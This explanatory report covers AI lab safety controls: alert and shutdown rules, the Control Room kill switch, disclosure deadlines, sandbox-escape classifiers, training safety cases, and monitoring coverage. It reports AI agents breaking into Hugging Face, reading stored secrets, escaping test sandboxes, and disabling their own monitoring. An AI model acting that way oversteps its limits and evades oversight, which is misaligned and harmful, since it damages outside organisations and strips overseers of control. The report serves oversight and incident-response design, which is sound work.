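| If the deadline passes | Staff access ends and training pauses |
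| Effect on release | No launch until the company has reviewed the full result |

The approver can use the last result to judge the delay. If the task length doubles every four months, the model would reach about 76% of the limit by 2 March and about 82% by 16 March. This leaves some margin, but a single model in heavy training can improve much faster than the trend, so the company also needs the weekly tests.

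The approver should be more reluctant to defer an evaluation if the reason is that staff are busy preparing a launch. The launch makes the result more urgent, and the same reason could be given before every launch.

### OpenAI's alert and shutdown rules

In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have another 30 minutes to either show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

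The rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, on-call staff confirmed the agents' activity but let the run continue, whereas under the new rule confirming it would be a reason to stop. The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. Two full half-hour periods after that day's alert would have ended at 13:03 UTC, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents reading the company's stored secrets at 14:43. But that alert concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI might not have graded it severe enough to page anyone.

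The report also included a commitment to decide who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In August this was still a plan, so it isn't evidence that these decisions have improved.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out a decision to stop. *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that halts a model's output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. A company could connect its bypass register to such a system, so that a job loses permission when its entry expires.

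Control Room doesn't address the time staff take to decide, which may have been most of the five and a half hours on 19 July. Stopping the model also doesn't stop a program it has already started on someone else's computer.

A monitored system must not control its own monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened their own monitoring during coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

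### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI published six reports with it. Any employee can flag a case. The target for publication is six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

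Complex cases have no fixed deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these. So the deadlines are firmest for the cases that matter least to outsiders. Complex investigations take longer, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a short first notice, as the EU's code of practice does for serious incidents.

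In October, Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI had informed more than 100 affected organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. That suggests OpenAI was searching seriously, but the notices were private, so the public would learn little from them.

### Anthropic's changes

After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection.

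Anthropic restarted paused work in stages. It had resumed most reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) by 31 August, but kept some high-risk environments off until someone could review them by hand, and others until it had a better classifier. A staged restart is safer than a single restart date because environments that still need work don't delay the others or go back into use with them.

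Outside organisations that test its models with reduced hacking safeguards now have to agree to a set of practices:

- They run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- They first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They confirm that each task is solvable.
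- They state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that could turn out to be false.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that breaks the limits.

These rules closely match the known causes. The first and fourth would have addressed the open connection and the false statement in Irregular's tests, and the third addresses the unsolvable tasks that kept OpenAI's agents searching. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally. However, it describes asking testers to commit to the rules and doesn't describe auditing whether they comply, so a contractor could still assume that somebody else had checked.

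The best evidence about Anthropic's controls predates the July discoveries. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to use. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Anthropic suspects that the freeze prevented worse incidents but cannot confirm it.

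Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is open to the same mistake, because it depends on people identifying false positives honestly and carefully. A responder who decides that an alert shows only normal behavior for a hacking test can end it in five minutes. A company could also have a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts each week.

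### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A bypass register records individual missing checks, while a safety case has to show why the remaining checks are enough.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend records that agents cannot alter and an alert that automatically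 pauses the affected run. The guidelines cover only training, not later use by staff or customers.

The operational part of the proposal is close to the controls in a register, with approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a record of dissent, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption would be a large improvement but not enough for sufficiently advanced systems. Ideally, he would also require approval from the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The second change is especially useful because blocked attempts are near misses and show which checks the company depends on.

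OpenAI quickly turned the proposal into a requirement. By November, Raj reported, every research job that runs agents needed an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access. The safety cases and reviews can stop a job or model from going ahead, but their value depends on the quality of the arguments people accept.

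Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests what that argument has to establish. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
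3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is very hard to support, because a developer can make it only about activity it has monitored. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that only about 75 to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, and it has not checked the repairs OpenAI says it has since made.

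On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, to examine its models and safeguards alongside the safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Until the assessors report, most of the evidence that the safety cases are sound comes from OpenAI, which writes and approves them.

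### Cost, false alarms and paperwork

These controls take time and staff. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and paused most new features. A competitor that skips this work can ship sooner. But much of the effort went into rebuilding systems that had grown faster than anyone could check them. Keeping a register takes far less work, and a company that finds it burdensome probably has a large number of checks turned off.

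False alarms are a more serious problem for the 30-minute rule. If a team gets five severe alerts a day and can clear four in time, it will pause something every day. Staff will then be under pressure to clear alerts too easily or make the monitor less sensitive. Control Room can limit the disruption from each false alarm by pausing one job instead of a whole research programme. Any change that makes a monitor less sensitive should also have an entry in the register, since it is a partial bypass.

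Another strong objection is that paperwork can take the place of judgement. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, so they treated the work as a formality and missed the danger.

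A company can guard against this by testing entries as well as reading them. An auditor might pick one entry a week, plant a fault and see whether the compensating measure catches it. Recording dissent also helps if someone is required to respond to it.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, argues that people need to look deeper than rules and laws, at culture. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and adds that people determined to get round a rule will manage it. Both are right that a register can't make a manager care about safety, but it can show people who do care that a bypass has expired, and give them a date and a name to ask about.

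### Hidden bypasses and blame-free reporting

If registering a bypass leads to awkward questions, some staff will mute the alert and say nothing. Software can catch some of these unregistered bypasses by comparing actual settings with the register every night. It can't detect a reviewer who approved a change without reading it, so the company also needs people to report their own lapses and those of their colleagues.

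Aviation has a well-tested way to encourage people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, partly because they were unlikely to confess mistakes directly to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a person who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

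An AI company could adopt similar terms. They would protect an engineer who reports a forgotten bypass within a day or two from discipline, but not someone who hid a bypass or switched off a monitor to get a better result. For cases in between, an investigator can ask whether a colleague with the same training and workload would probably have done the same. If so, punishing one person won't fix much. The rules need to cover managers too, or an engineer may report a muted monitor while the person who demanded the muting never appears in the record.

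OpenAI's disclosure system lets any employee flag an incident, but the company's own teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. Employees might trust an outside recipient more, as pilots trust NASA. A company can promise not to discipline an engineer who reports a muted monitor, but it cannot guarantee on its own that a court or a state attorney general will never demand the report.
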